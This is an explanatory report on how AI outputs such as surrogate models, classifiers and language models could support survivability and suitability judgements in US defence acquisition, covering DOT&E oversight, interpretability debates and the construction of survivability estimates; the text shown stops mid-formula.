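# Explaining AI-Supported Judgements in Defence Acquisition

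## How acquisition judgements are made and where AI enters

Defence acquisition is the process by which a government develops, buys and fields equipment for its armed forces. It starts with a statement of what the forces need and continues through design, contract, testing, production and delivery, usually well beyond that, since armies keep modifying their equipment. Officials must judge things that nobody can observe directly in peacetime, such as whether a vehicle's crew would survive a mine blast, whether ordinary soldiers could keep the engine running on campaign, and whether the radios would still pass data with a whole brigade on the network. They base these judgements on tests, simulations, repair records and the documents that bidders submit.

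AI can do part of this work, such as predicting a test result, sorting records into categories, summarising reports or drafting a finding. An AI-supported assessment is a judgement about a system or a bid that draws on such an output. Most of the public evidence on the subject comes from the United States. The central institution there is an unusual one, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work.

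### Three judgements about one vehicle

Survivability is a system's ability to avoid or withstand attack and still carry out its mission. Suitability is how well people can operate and support the system in the field, including its reliability, availability, maintenance and training requirements. System integration means making components and separate systems work together as one capability.

The US Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) gives an example of each. BAE Systems builds the tracked vehicle in York, Pennsylvania, to carry supplies, casualties, command posts and heavy mortars. The Army ran live-fire tests, which use real munitions, to assess the survivability of the armour in fiscal 2017 and the hull in fiscal 2018. DOT&E reported minor vulnerabilities in the design, based on a preliminary assessment.

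A track that performs well under fire can still be hard for soldiers to change, which is a matter of suitability. In February 2025, for example, soldiers at the Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland removed a complete composite rubber track from an AMPV and reinstalled it, using a recovery vehicle, while DOT&E staff watched. The Army also asked the soldiers about ride quality and routine maintenance.

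Integration was one reason for buying the AMPV. It replaces the M113, and DOT&E's *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)* lists the older vehicle's limited ability to take on later technology, such as the Army Network, among its shortcomings. An assessor has to judge whether radios and computers will run together inside the AMPV on the available power and cooling, and whether they will exchange data with other users.

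DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses systems for operational effectiveness (whether a unit can do its mission with the system), suitability, survivability and lethality. It has no separate verdict on integration, and integration faults appear under those headings. The office lists poor network connectivity as a common problem, along with immature software and poor reliability. The judgements also affect each other, since poor reliability can make a system less effective.

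### Who supplies the evidence and who decides

The first decision that relies on these judgements is the choice of a contractor, made through a formal process called source selection. Evaluators rate the proposals against criteria that the bidders have seen, and a source selection authority makes the decision. Under the federal procurement rules, this authority is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. The bidders themselves write much of the evidence used at this stage. The disputed White Sands bid evaluation was part of a source selection.

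The next step is to approve a design. In the US system, a milestone decision authority, an official whose rank depends on the programme's size, decides whether the programme can move to the next phase. DOT&E recorded that the Army approved Milestone C for the AMPV after soldiers tried prototypes in a limited user test in September 2018. Milestone C authorised low-rate initial production, a small run that supplies vehicles for testing and shows that the factory can build them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)* counts 24 items that DOT&E and the Army's own testers still wanted BAE to correct before the next big test.

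Full production has the strictest requirements. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* (section 4171 of title 10), a major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. The next section also requires realistic survivability testing. The AMPV finished live-fire tests of complete vehicles in May 2022 and its operational test in July 2022. In January 2023 DOT&E reported that the vehicle was effective and suitable, with a classified annex on survivability. The Army Acquisition Executive, the service's senior buying official, was responsible for the full-production decision and, according to DOT&E, was to have both the test report and the annex when making it.

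Fielding, the handover to units, can begin before other acquisition steps are complete. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Army finished equipping a unit at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in March 2023, and that BAE received the full-production contract that September, with a first order of $797 million and a potential total of $1.6 billion. The rubber track later reopened the question of survivability on a vehicle already in service. The Army planned live-fire tests of the track for the spring of 2026, and DOT&E planned a classified report for the last quarter of that year.

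Several groups produce the evidence for these judgements. The contractor tests its own product, the programme office runs developmental tests, and each service has an operational test agency that is independent of the programme office. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, describes as the Navy's only independent command of this kind. Between March and December 2024, the Marine Corps agency fired on a new version of its amphibious combat vehicle. DOT&E had approved the test plans, and its staff observed. Intelligence specialists also contribute. DOT&E describes a case in which they attended damage assessment meetings for an armoured combat system to check that the testing addressed every relevant threat.

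Federal law limits the manufacturer's role in operational testing. According to the summary on PolicyRisk, a website that reprints federal statutes, a contractor's employees may not conduct operational tests of a system they have worked on, and a firm that helped develop or build the system generally needs a written waiver to advise on those tests. Congress wrote these rules with people in mind, so it is less clear how far they would apply to a contractor's predictive model if testers used one to help score the results.

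The testers do not make the final decision. According to DOT&E, the F-35 fighter completed its operational testing in September 2023, DOT&E reported in February 2024, and the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment approved full production in March, when the aircraft had already been in service for nine years. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead* describes the shortcomings in the February report as serious. The law requires a completed test and a report before full production, but the report does not have to be favourable. The official who decides is therefore usually someone who did none of the analysis, has to rely on another person's account of it, and is free to weigh it against cost, schedule and the threat.

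In Australia, elected ministers approve large defence projects, a decision that in the American system often falls to an acquisition official. Ministers have long done this in two stages, using evidence and advice from the Department of Defence. The "first pass" narrows the options, and the "second pass" commits the money.

### The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation

Congress created the post in 1983. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The Director approves test plans and advises the Secretary of Defense, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, including in its documents. The Director also reports independently to the Secretary and to Congress on how a system performed and whether the testing was good enough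 to judge its performance.

DOT&E had 173 systems under oversight in fiscal 2025, according to the annual report of March 2026. It approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans and turned down one of each, both because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulation models and get them officially accepted for use in the assessment. In the 26 evaluations where the office judged the testing itself, it found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four.

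DOT&E found three of the 13 systems it could assess for suitability to be suitable, compared with 77 of 159 over the previous nine years. It found six of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. These numbers are too small to show much of a trend, since two different verdicts would have changed the survivability rate by 17 percentage points. The systems that fell short on suitability had problems with reliability, availability, safety and training, while those that fell short on survivability were mainly vulnerable to cyber attack. The office lacked the data to reach one or more of the verdicts in ten of its 28 system evaluations.

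Carroll Quade signed the report as the official performing the Director's duties, without holding the post. His office was much smaller than his predecessors'. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or had no basis in statute. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists DOT&E's authorised civilian posts by branch. The total was 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare branch, which would naturally handle an armoured vehicle, went from 19 posts to four and then to five. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting total of 126, which fits better with the cut of nearly 100 posts reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent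 DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's table may leave some posts out.

The office has lost about half its posts by GAO's count and nearly two-thirds by the higher one, and GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. The remaining staff each follow more programmes, sometimes in kinds of warfare they do not know well. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though part of that fall came from merging entries and reviewing which programmes belonged on the list. Coverage is thinnest on the "middle tier" route, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times reports that 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the list in February 2026. GAO put to Congress the open question of whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes.

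The Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, manages the repository that holds DOT&E's digital test data. GAO asked whether the department needs a repository of its own. This may matter more once AI is involved, because anyone who wanted to train a model on past tests, or check one against them, would need that data.

The public can also see less than before. On 30 July 2026 the office took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has archived copies. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses.

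### AI in the product and AI in the assessment

This report is about AI used to assess a product, rather than AI built into it. In a hypothetical case, an analyst uses a statistical model to predict whether an armoured vehicle's hull would survive a mine. Reviewers then have to find out whether they can rely on what the model contributed to the verdict. The same vehicle might also carry software that recognises targets, but that AI is part of the product, and testers have to find out whether it works.

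Official documents cover the assessment of AI systems much more than the use of AI to assess other systems, and the shared vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. For example, in fiscal 2025 DOT&E completed a task for Congress titled "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability". The title suggests that the task concerns whether AI systems survive attack, rather than the use of AI to judge whether a vehicle would.

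A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems also concerns AI in the product being acquired. It lists properties that make these systems difficult to test: small changes in the input can change the output, some models are complex and opaque and have a great many parameters, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. These properties, along with constant updates, make it hard for test teams to generalise from a particular test to the evaluation that an acquisition decision needs. The same properties should concern anyone who uses such a model to make assessments, though this is an inference, since the guidebook discusses AI as the thing being tested.

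In practice, AI in a product may be hard to separate from AI used to assess it. DOT&E intends to work with industry to embed diagnostics in software-heavy systems so that deficiencies show up early. If a future vehicle's diagnostics used machine learning to predict failures, and evaluators took those predictions as evidence of reliability, the same model would be part of both the vehicle and its assessment.

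### Surrogates, classifiers and language models

A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that analysts train to imitate a slower simulation or a set of test results. In an invented example, a blast simulation takes two days to calculate how far a hull floor bends, given the plate thickness and the size and position of the charge. These conditions are *x*, and the simulation's result is *f(x)*. Analysts run the simulation 200 times over a range of conditions and fit a quick function *g(x)* to the results, typically by minimising the sum of the squared errors, (*f(x)* − *g(x)*)². They test *g* on runs they held back from the fitting, and if it does well they can try ten thousand designs in a minute. However, *g* may differ from the simulation, and the simulation may differ from the real hull, and testing on held-back runs measures only the first of these errors.

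Ordinary simulation is well established in this field. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* describes how it uses data from live-fire tests. For instance, testers fire fragments into wiring bundles to learn what counts as damage to a critical component, and analysts use those criteria to predict the probability of a kill for the component, the system and the whole target. In fiscal 2025 the programme ran more than 60 experiments on the debris a penetrator throws off behind armour. The F-35's testing also depended on a simulator, because open-air ranges could not reproduce dense enemy defences, and DOT&E credits that simulator with making the test adequate.

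DOT&E does not describe any of this as AI. Its munitions programme is developing a "surrogation" tool that lets experts derive stand-in vulnerability data for laser targets from an existing database, but nothing in its description indicates machine learning. Testers also use "surrogate" for a drone or vehicle that represents the enemy in a trial, so the term does not always refer to a model. Using a machine-learned surrogate to judge the survivability of a system the Pentagon is buying is still only a proposal in these accounts, though classified work may differ.

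Even if such a surrogate were accurate, it could not stand in for the operational test, because operational test and evaluation under section 4171 cannot rest solely on computer models, simulation or document analysis. It could still help to choose a design or pick the shots worth firing. A surrogate would also be limited by the model it was trained on. DOT&E found in its 2025 evaluations that some vulnerability models leave out certain ways in which a system can fail, and a surrogate trained on such a model would miss the same failures. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* adds that adversaries now develop weapons faster than the department develops validated, high-fidelity models.

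Classifiers assign each record to a category. In suitability work, these categories can affect whether a system meets a requirement. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a vehicle runs for 1,000 hours and its crews report ten breakdowns. Its mean time between failures is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 hours. If a classifier attributes two of the ten to operator error based on the repair notes, and those two are excluded, the figure becomes 1,000 ÷ 8, or 125 hours. The same vehicle may now meet a requirement that it would have missed.

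Some trials and near-trials of AI have taken place here, though most are only loosely related to the subject. The clearest case of AI meant for assessment is a cyber tool called CADAVER. DOT&E describes it as "intended" to use AI and machine learning to find vulnerabilities in complex software. Development finished in fiscal 2025, but DOT&E's account names no system assessed with it. The office has also surveyed and demonstrated AI aids for its cyber red teams, the specialists who attack a system to test it. HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a commercial site's copy of the budget text, says the first enhancements were expected to be deployed early in fiscal 2025, but it does not show that they were used.

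NCMS's *Improving Critical Engineering and Logistical Processes to Address Aviation Supply Chain Constraints* announces work on machine-learning models that would predict failures in military aircraft. This is development work on maintaining aircraft already in service, so it is not evidence of how officials judge purchases. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), a research body that works for the Pentagon, lists machine learning for test and evaluation among its research initiatives. DOT&E still writes that the test community will need better infrastructure for automated data reduction and analysis.

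A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can condense a thousand pages of test reports or draft a finding that a vehicle is hard to maintain. This has obvious appeal for DOT&E, an office with 45 authorised civilian posts that published 43 reports in a year. However, the introduction and executive summary of its annual report do not describe a language model summarising evidence or drafting a finding. On AI for the office's own work, they include only an aim to organise test data in preparation for it. This use therefore counts as proposed in weapons testing. Source selection involves different documents and officials, so applying evidence from one setting to the other requires justification.

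All three tools can be opaque, which means that a person who inspects the model cannot follow how it got from its inputs to its output. The model may be too complex, or its supplier may not reveal how it works. An interpretable model is one a person can follow directly. Eucalyptus, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tool that the Pentagon's live-fire programme has extended, is close to interpretable. It uses engineering principles to build a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures combine to disable a system, and an engineer can check the tree branch by branch.

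When a model is opaque, people ask for an explanation. This can mean an account of why the model gave its output or why an official reached a judgement with that output available, and readers of an assessment need to know which they are being given. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. If the position of the charge drove a surrogate model's prediction that the hull would fail, but the explanation cites the thickness of the plate, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to an armour engineer.

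## Why an accurate prediction may not be enough

If an explanation can sound sensible and still be unfaithful, why should anyone want one when the predictions have a good record? Demand for explanations is common in defence. In a short learning note, the Royal Australian Air Force tells defence organisations to prioritise transparency and explainability, but does not say why.

Reasons for a prediction can help reviewers find errors and judge whether a result carries over to untested conditions. They can also show engineers what to change and allow an official to answer for the choice. Each of these four arguments for requiring reasons depends on a different premise, and an explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) similarly propose matching the kind of explanation to the application.

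### What reasons are for

A model can make accurate predictions for a bad reason. Suppose an army tests most of its weak hulls at one range and most of its strong hulls at another, and the records include a code for the range. A model could predict hull failure quite accurately from that code. Shots held back for testing would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same two ranges. An attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output, would give the range code the largest share, and an engineer would see that something was wrong.

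In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the training recordings of an emotion classifier so that the model came to rely on them, then checked whether an explanation method would point to the coughs. It did, with an average score of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a reviewer usually does not know in advance what to look for, as these researchers did. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such false patterns a significant challenge for current methods. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adds that unusual model behaviour may be valid but rare, so subject experts often have to inspect it by hand.

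An explanation therefore helps a reviewer find errors only if it is faithful and the reviewer knows enough to recognise a wrong reason. Otherwise, it can do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, classify less accurately.

Some errors are easier to find by checking the data than by explaining the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong. Showing her the record would reveal the mistake more reliably than explaining the model. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American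 courts that needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, more than half of the forms would contain a mistake, compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs.

The reasons behind a prediction matter more when a vehicle will face conditions that nobody has tested. A model's test score is an average over the cases in the test. According to Huang and Grote, it is a good guide to future performance only when there are enough test cases and the future cases come from the same mix of conditions. When both are true, the score is equally reliable whether or not anyone understands the model. If the enemy lays a heavier mine, or the army moves from the desert to the Arctic, the mix changes and the score is no longer a reliable estimate of how well the model will perform.

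An engineer may be able to use the mechanism to argue that a model will work beyond the conditions in which it was tested. If the model's prediction depends on the size of the blast, the height of the hull and the thickness of the plate, and the same physics connects them when the mine is heavier, there is some reason to trust the prediction for a heavier mine. The argument might fail in the Arctic, because some steels turn brittle in the cold and a model trained on desert tests may have no input for temperature. To assess such an argument, reviewers need more than an explanation of a single prediction. They need to see how the model behaves across the whole range of each input and where its domain of validity (the range of conditions in which evidence supports using it) ends. They also need independent grounds for thinking the same physics applies, because an explanation of the model shows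 which patterns it uses but cannot establish that those patterns are causes.

Engineers who want to improve a design need more than an accurate prediction. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. In an invented example, if the floor had been four millimetres thicker, the model would have predicted that the hull holds. Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual does not specify how to make the change, and that treating it as advice assumes the inputs are independent. On a real vehicle they rarely are. A thicker floor adds weight, which makes the vehicle sit lower and brings the hull closer to the mine. Several other changes might also have reversed the prediction, some of them cheaper.

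The argument from design therefore depends on the model's patterns being causal, but the patterns in an accurate model may not be causal. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking matched the records because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Engineers need a causal account, preferably one they have checked by changing the part and testing it again.

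The argument from accountability is about the official more than the model. It rests on the political premise that people who exercise public authority owe others reasons open to dispute. Someone has to tell ministers, legislators, losing bidders and sometimes bereaved families why the state bought a particular vehicle, and the law may require a written record of the award. Officials therefore need to explain their judgement, including how much weight they gave the model's output and why. Huang and Grote write mainly about fully automated decisions, such as those on loans and jobs. They set aside cases in which a person makes the final decision, because anyone contesting such a decision would also need to know how that person used the model. This complication applies to acquisition, where officials make the final decision.

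### The case against requiring explanations

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024), a military ethics article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, questions the demand for explainable AI. Wood argues that soldiers can use an autonomous weapon responsibly without knowing why it selects a particular target, as long as they can predict when it will work and when it will not. The article concerns weapons and the people who use them in combat, and does not discuss acquisition.

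Wood compares an AI system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Explanations may even do harm. Soldiers have little time to read them, and commanders may treat explainability as a "check box" and give the system to people who do not know it well.

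Some of this does not apply to buying equipment. Evaluators usually have weeks to decide, while a soldier may have seconds. An official who approves one armoured vehicle in a decade lacks a handler's familiarity with the model, though an analyst who has run it on many programmes might have it. The check-box worry applies almost unchanged, since a reviewer could pass a weak assessment because it has an attribution chart attached. Wood also accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design and troubleshoot a system. That concession matters a great deal in acquisition, because much of the work before full production is finding and correcting faults.

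A broader objection is that human experts are opaque too. An experienced armour engineer may correctly predict that a weld will fail without being able to explain how she knows. London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that medical professionals routinely overestimate their diagnostic and predictive abilities and undervalue statistical methods. Huang and Grote report that critics of a right to explanation see a double standard in asking more of algorithms than of existing institutions.

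This is fair up to a point, and people's accounts of their own reasoning can be inaccurate too. But reviewers can ask the engineer what would change her mind and whether she has ever seen a hull like this one. The law also does not let the Pentagon put a major system into full production on her word alone. The consistent response is to check her past predictions as strictly as the model's.

Opponents can also point out that plausible explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. By contrast, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. A ministry that preferred a well-explained model to a well-tested one could repeat the surgeons' mistake.

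There is little evidence that explanations make people better at their work. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites earlier research indicating that they do not reliably improve performance. Researchers also rarely test explanations with people, as reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). This is a decisive objection to any rule that would let an explanation replace a test, but a weaker one where nobody can run the test.

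One objection to requiring explanations is that opaque models may be more accurate, in which case the requirement would exclude the better tool. In survivability work, that could lead to deaths. Critics in medicine have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers them partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box.

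Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which improved performance significantly. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of plate thickness and charge mass, rather than for raw data such as video of a blast.

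Other comparisons are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones, and a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The same few methods tended to do best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. An army that tried only one interpretable classifier could easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

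A common compromise is to keep the opaque model and fit a separate explanation to it afterwards. Rudin objects that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases are wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding and help clinicians justify their decisions. Blackman reviewed the medical debate and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability. An opaque acquisition model that advises an official is likewise less objectionable than one that acts autonomously, provided that the official does more than approve its output.

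### A choice between 5% and 8% error

In an invented example, an army must choose between two models that predict whether a hull floor will protect the crew from a mine. The opaque model is wrong in 5% of tested cases and the interpretable one in 8%.

The army should first check whether the gap in accuracy could be chance. On 200 test cases, the opaque model made 10 errors and the interpretable model made 16. If the two sets of errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 cases, the same gap would be nearly four standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The type of error also matters. If the opaque model passed eight unsafe hulls and the interpretable model passed only four, the interpretable model might be safer despite making more errors overall.

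If the gap is real and the errors are similar in kind, there is a stronger case for using the opaque model on hulls and mines like those in the tests. It would make about 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, compared with 80 for the interpretable model. To match it, reviewers who read the interpretable model's reasons would have to correct 30 of those 80 errors, or 37.5%, without changing any correct predictions. The research on human performance gives little reason to assume that they would.

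Now suppose that the enemy introduces a mine heavier than any in the tests. Let *w* be the share of future cases that involve the new mine, and let *a* and *b* be the error rates of the opaque and interpretable models against it, in percentage points. The interpretable model makes fewer errors overall if

*w*(*a* − *b*) > 3(1 − *w*).

If one case in five involves the new mine, the interpretable model must be more than 12 points better on those cases to make up for being worse on the others. But nobody knows *a* or *b*.

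Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Their interpretable model adds up curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs, which a person can plot. They compared it with LightGBM, a widely used opaque method that combines many decision trees. For each dataset, they removed a region from the middle of the data, trained both models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

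The interpretable model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets and more on the other four. On a concrete-strength dataset, its *R*² fell by 0.19, compared with 0.46 for LightGBM. Its average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median is about 0.12. The comparison leaves out 13 datasets on which neither model beat guessing the average in the missing region. None of the data concerned weapons. Each missing region also had data around it, whereas a heavier mine is outside the range the army has tested.

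This is a modest reason to favour the interpretable model for the new mine, but far from enough to approve the hull. More practically, an engineer can plot the interpretable model's prediction against charge mass and see how the curve behaves beyond the largest charge tested. Dimitriadis and colleagues show the training data beneath each curve, and some of their curves bend sharply where there are no data. An engineer who saw such a bend would know where to fire the next live shots, and the official should wait for those results before relying on either model.

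The answer changes again if the army can test many similar cases cheaply. Suppose the models predict whether a fragment will cut a bundle of wiring, which costs far less to destroy than a vehicle. Testers fire 1,000 new fragments, including the type that worries them, and the opaque model is wrong about 50 of them. Its error rate for that mix of fragments is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, and the army has little need to argue from the mechanism. If the army needs an error rate for the new type alone, it can fire more fragments of that type.

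This is not possible with whole vehicles. If testers fire at five hulls and the model predicts all five results correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The army would have to rely much more on physical reasoning, with fewer results to check that reasoning against.

### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Explaining why a model gave an output is different from justifying a decision to act on it. Huang and Grote treat the justification for using a model as depending on its record over all its cases, along with considerations such as fairness and legitimacy. Experts build that record through testing and monitoring, and other people are entitled to an assurance that this work meets proper standards without having to repeat it.

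An official can therefore justify a choice of hull without understanding how the opaque model works internally. In the invented case, she could write that the model was wrong in 5% of 2,000 tests, that those tests covered the mines named in the requirement, that live shots at the new hull agreed with the predictions, and that she judged the remaining risk acceptable given the alternatives. Writing only that the model gave the hull a score of 0.93 would not justify the choice, because the score does not show what the model predicts, how often it is wrong, whether this hull resembles the ones in the tests, or what a mistake would cause.

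She also needs to know what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not realise this when they combine the score with what they know of the case. A blast model might likewise omit fire in the fuel tank. A list of the model's inputs and outputs would show the gap, even if the supplier kept everything else secret.

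Transparency does not guarantee a good decision either. An official could understand every step of an interpretable model and still buy a vehicle too heavy for the bridges on its planned routes, because the model did not include bridge weight limits.

A model's good overall record may not settle a dispute about one vehicle. Huang and Grote observe that someone who challenges a model with 95% accuracy has to show that their case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. A manufacturer with a composite hull could make that argument if every hull in the tests was steel. The official would then need evidence about composite hulls, not just the overall error rate.

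## Explaining a survivability prediction

A manufacturer who disputes a prediction about a composite hull first has to know what the model predicted. In survivability work it is usually one term in a short formula for a single attack:

*P*(survival) = 1 − *P*(hit) × *P*(kill given hit).

*P*(hit) is the chance that the weapon hits the vehicle, and *P*(kill given hit), the kill probability, is the chance that a hit kills it. Engineers call these susceptibility and vulnerability, as Bryant explains for aircraft in *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability* (2021). If the weapon hits half the time and 35% of hits kill the vehicle, the chance of survival is 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.825.

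Bryant distinguishes an attrition kill, which permanently destroys the aircraft, from a mission kill, after which the mission has failed but the aircraft can fight again. For an armoured vehicle, a fragment through the radiator might be only a mission kill. *Survivability Approach to Increase the Resilience of Critical Systems* (Annunziata, Lomazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad definition, the likelihood that a threat renders the platform inoperative. A reviewer who doesn't know which definition the analysts chose can't interpret the number or compare it with another bidder's.

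The hit probability also depends on earlier steps, because an enemy must detect a vehicle and aim at it before hitting it. For combat vehicles, Wheaton combines the probabilities of detection, acquisition, hit, penetration and kill into a chance of survival against each threat, then weights the threats to get an overall figure. Suppose a vehicle survives 90% of attacks with artillery shells and 50% of attacks with guided missiles. Its overall chance of survival is 82% if shells make up four attacks in five, and 70% if they make up half. The weights are a judgement about the enemy, and an explanation of the kill probability will not show them.

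The formula also covers only one attack. A vehicle with a 0.825 chance of surviving each of three independent attacks would have a 0.56 chance of surviving all three. Repeated attacks probably aren't independent, since a damaged vehicle is easier to kill.

Analysts have long calculated the kill probability from the vehicle's layout. DSIAC, the Pentagon's information centre for defence systems, describes a tool called COVART that traces straight lines through a digital model of the target. Where a line meets a critical component, COVART applies a probability that the hit disables it, then uses these probabilities to calculate the target's vulnerable area. In an invented example, a vehicle presents 10 square metres to the attacker. The engine takes up 2 square metres, and half the hits there kill the vehicle, so it adds 1 square metre of vulnerable area. Fuel and ammunition take up another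 4, and a quarter of the hits there kill the vehicle, so they add 1 more. If a hit is equally likely anywhere, the kill probability is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20.

The user supplies the component probabilities. Some come from firing tests and some may come from an expert's judgement, and both kinds contribute to the 0.20 figure before anyone applies AI.

### Training a surrogate model

More detailed simulations, which model the physics of the impact, can be slow. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Ground Vehicle Systems Enabled with Active Protection Systems (APS)*, Kulkarni, Babu and colleagues (2023) give a run time of a day for one simulation, compared with a fraction of a second for a surrogate. They study vehicles that shoot down incoming weapons, so the simulation has to cover both the interception and whatever still reaches the hull.

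To train a surrogate, analysts first decide what it should predict, including what counts as a kill, and list the inputs that might affect the result. For a fragment, these could be its mass, speed and angle, and the thickness and material of the armour. They also set a range for each input, which matters later because the surrogate will return a number that looks reliable even for a fragment twice as heavy as any in its training data.

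Next they choose which cases to simulate. Testing every combination is impossible, so many use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal slices and samples each slice once. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method* (2022) used it to generate 2,000 cases of a projectile striking a target. The researchers trained neural networks on 1,500 of them to predict whether the result would exceed a limit, such as 1.03 centimetres, and kept the other 500 for testing. In a typical run, the lowest error was 0.005 on the training cases and 0.0287 on the test cases, nearly six times as large, so a supplier who quotes only the training error makes the model look more accurate than it is on new cases.

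The analysts then run the simulation on each case and record the output. When the output is a probability, they may have to run the same case many times, varying details such as where the fragment lands, and calculate the share of runs that end in a kill.

The program then fits the surrogate to the data, usually needing many passes to reduce the squared error. Too many passes can make the surrogate memorise the training cases. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) simulated a projectile hitting a plate, with 864 small elements for the projectile and 70,000 for the plate, and trained a network to predict from ten inputs how far the back of the plate would bulge. The researchers kept the version from pass 204, where the error on a separate validation set was lowest, and compared its predictions with the simulation's on a third set of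 cases. The two agreed well, but the comparison did not include a real plate.

Live-fire data are awkward to use in fitting because a simulation can return a kill probability such as 0.35, whereas a live shot either kills the vehicle or doesn't. For live shots, analysts can use a different measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed result. If the shot kills, a prediction of 0.60 gives an error of 0.51 and a prediction of 0.20 gives an error of 1.61, so fitting moves predictions towards the observed results. But one shot carries little information. To measure a kill probability near 0.35 to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, testers would need almost 90 shots under the same conditions, and nobody will destroy that many vehicles to measure it.

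Simulated cases therefore tend to outnumber live ones. *Fusion of Ensemble Learning and Terminal Ballistics* describes a model of how deep projectiles penetrate composite materials, trained on 53 ballistic tests and 278 simulations. If every case in such a mixture counts equally, the simulation has about five times the influence of the firings. Analysts can give real shots more weight, or train on the simulation first and then use the shots to fit a correction:

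prediction = *g*(*x*) + *d*(*x*),

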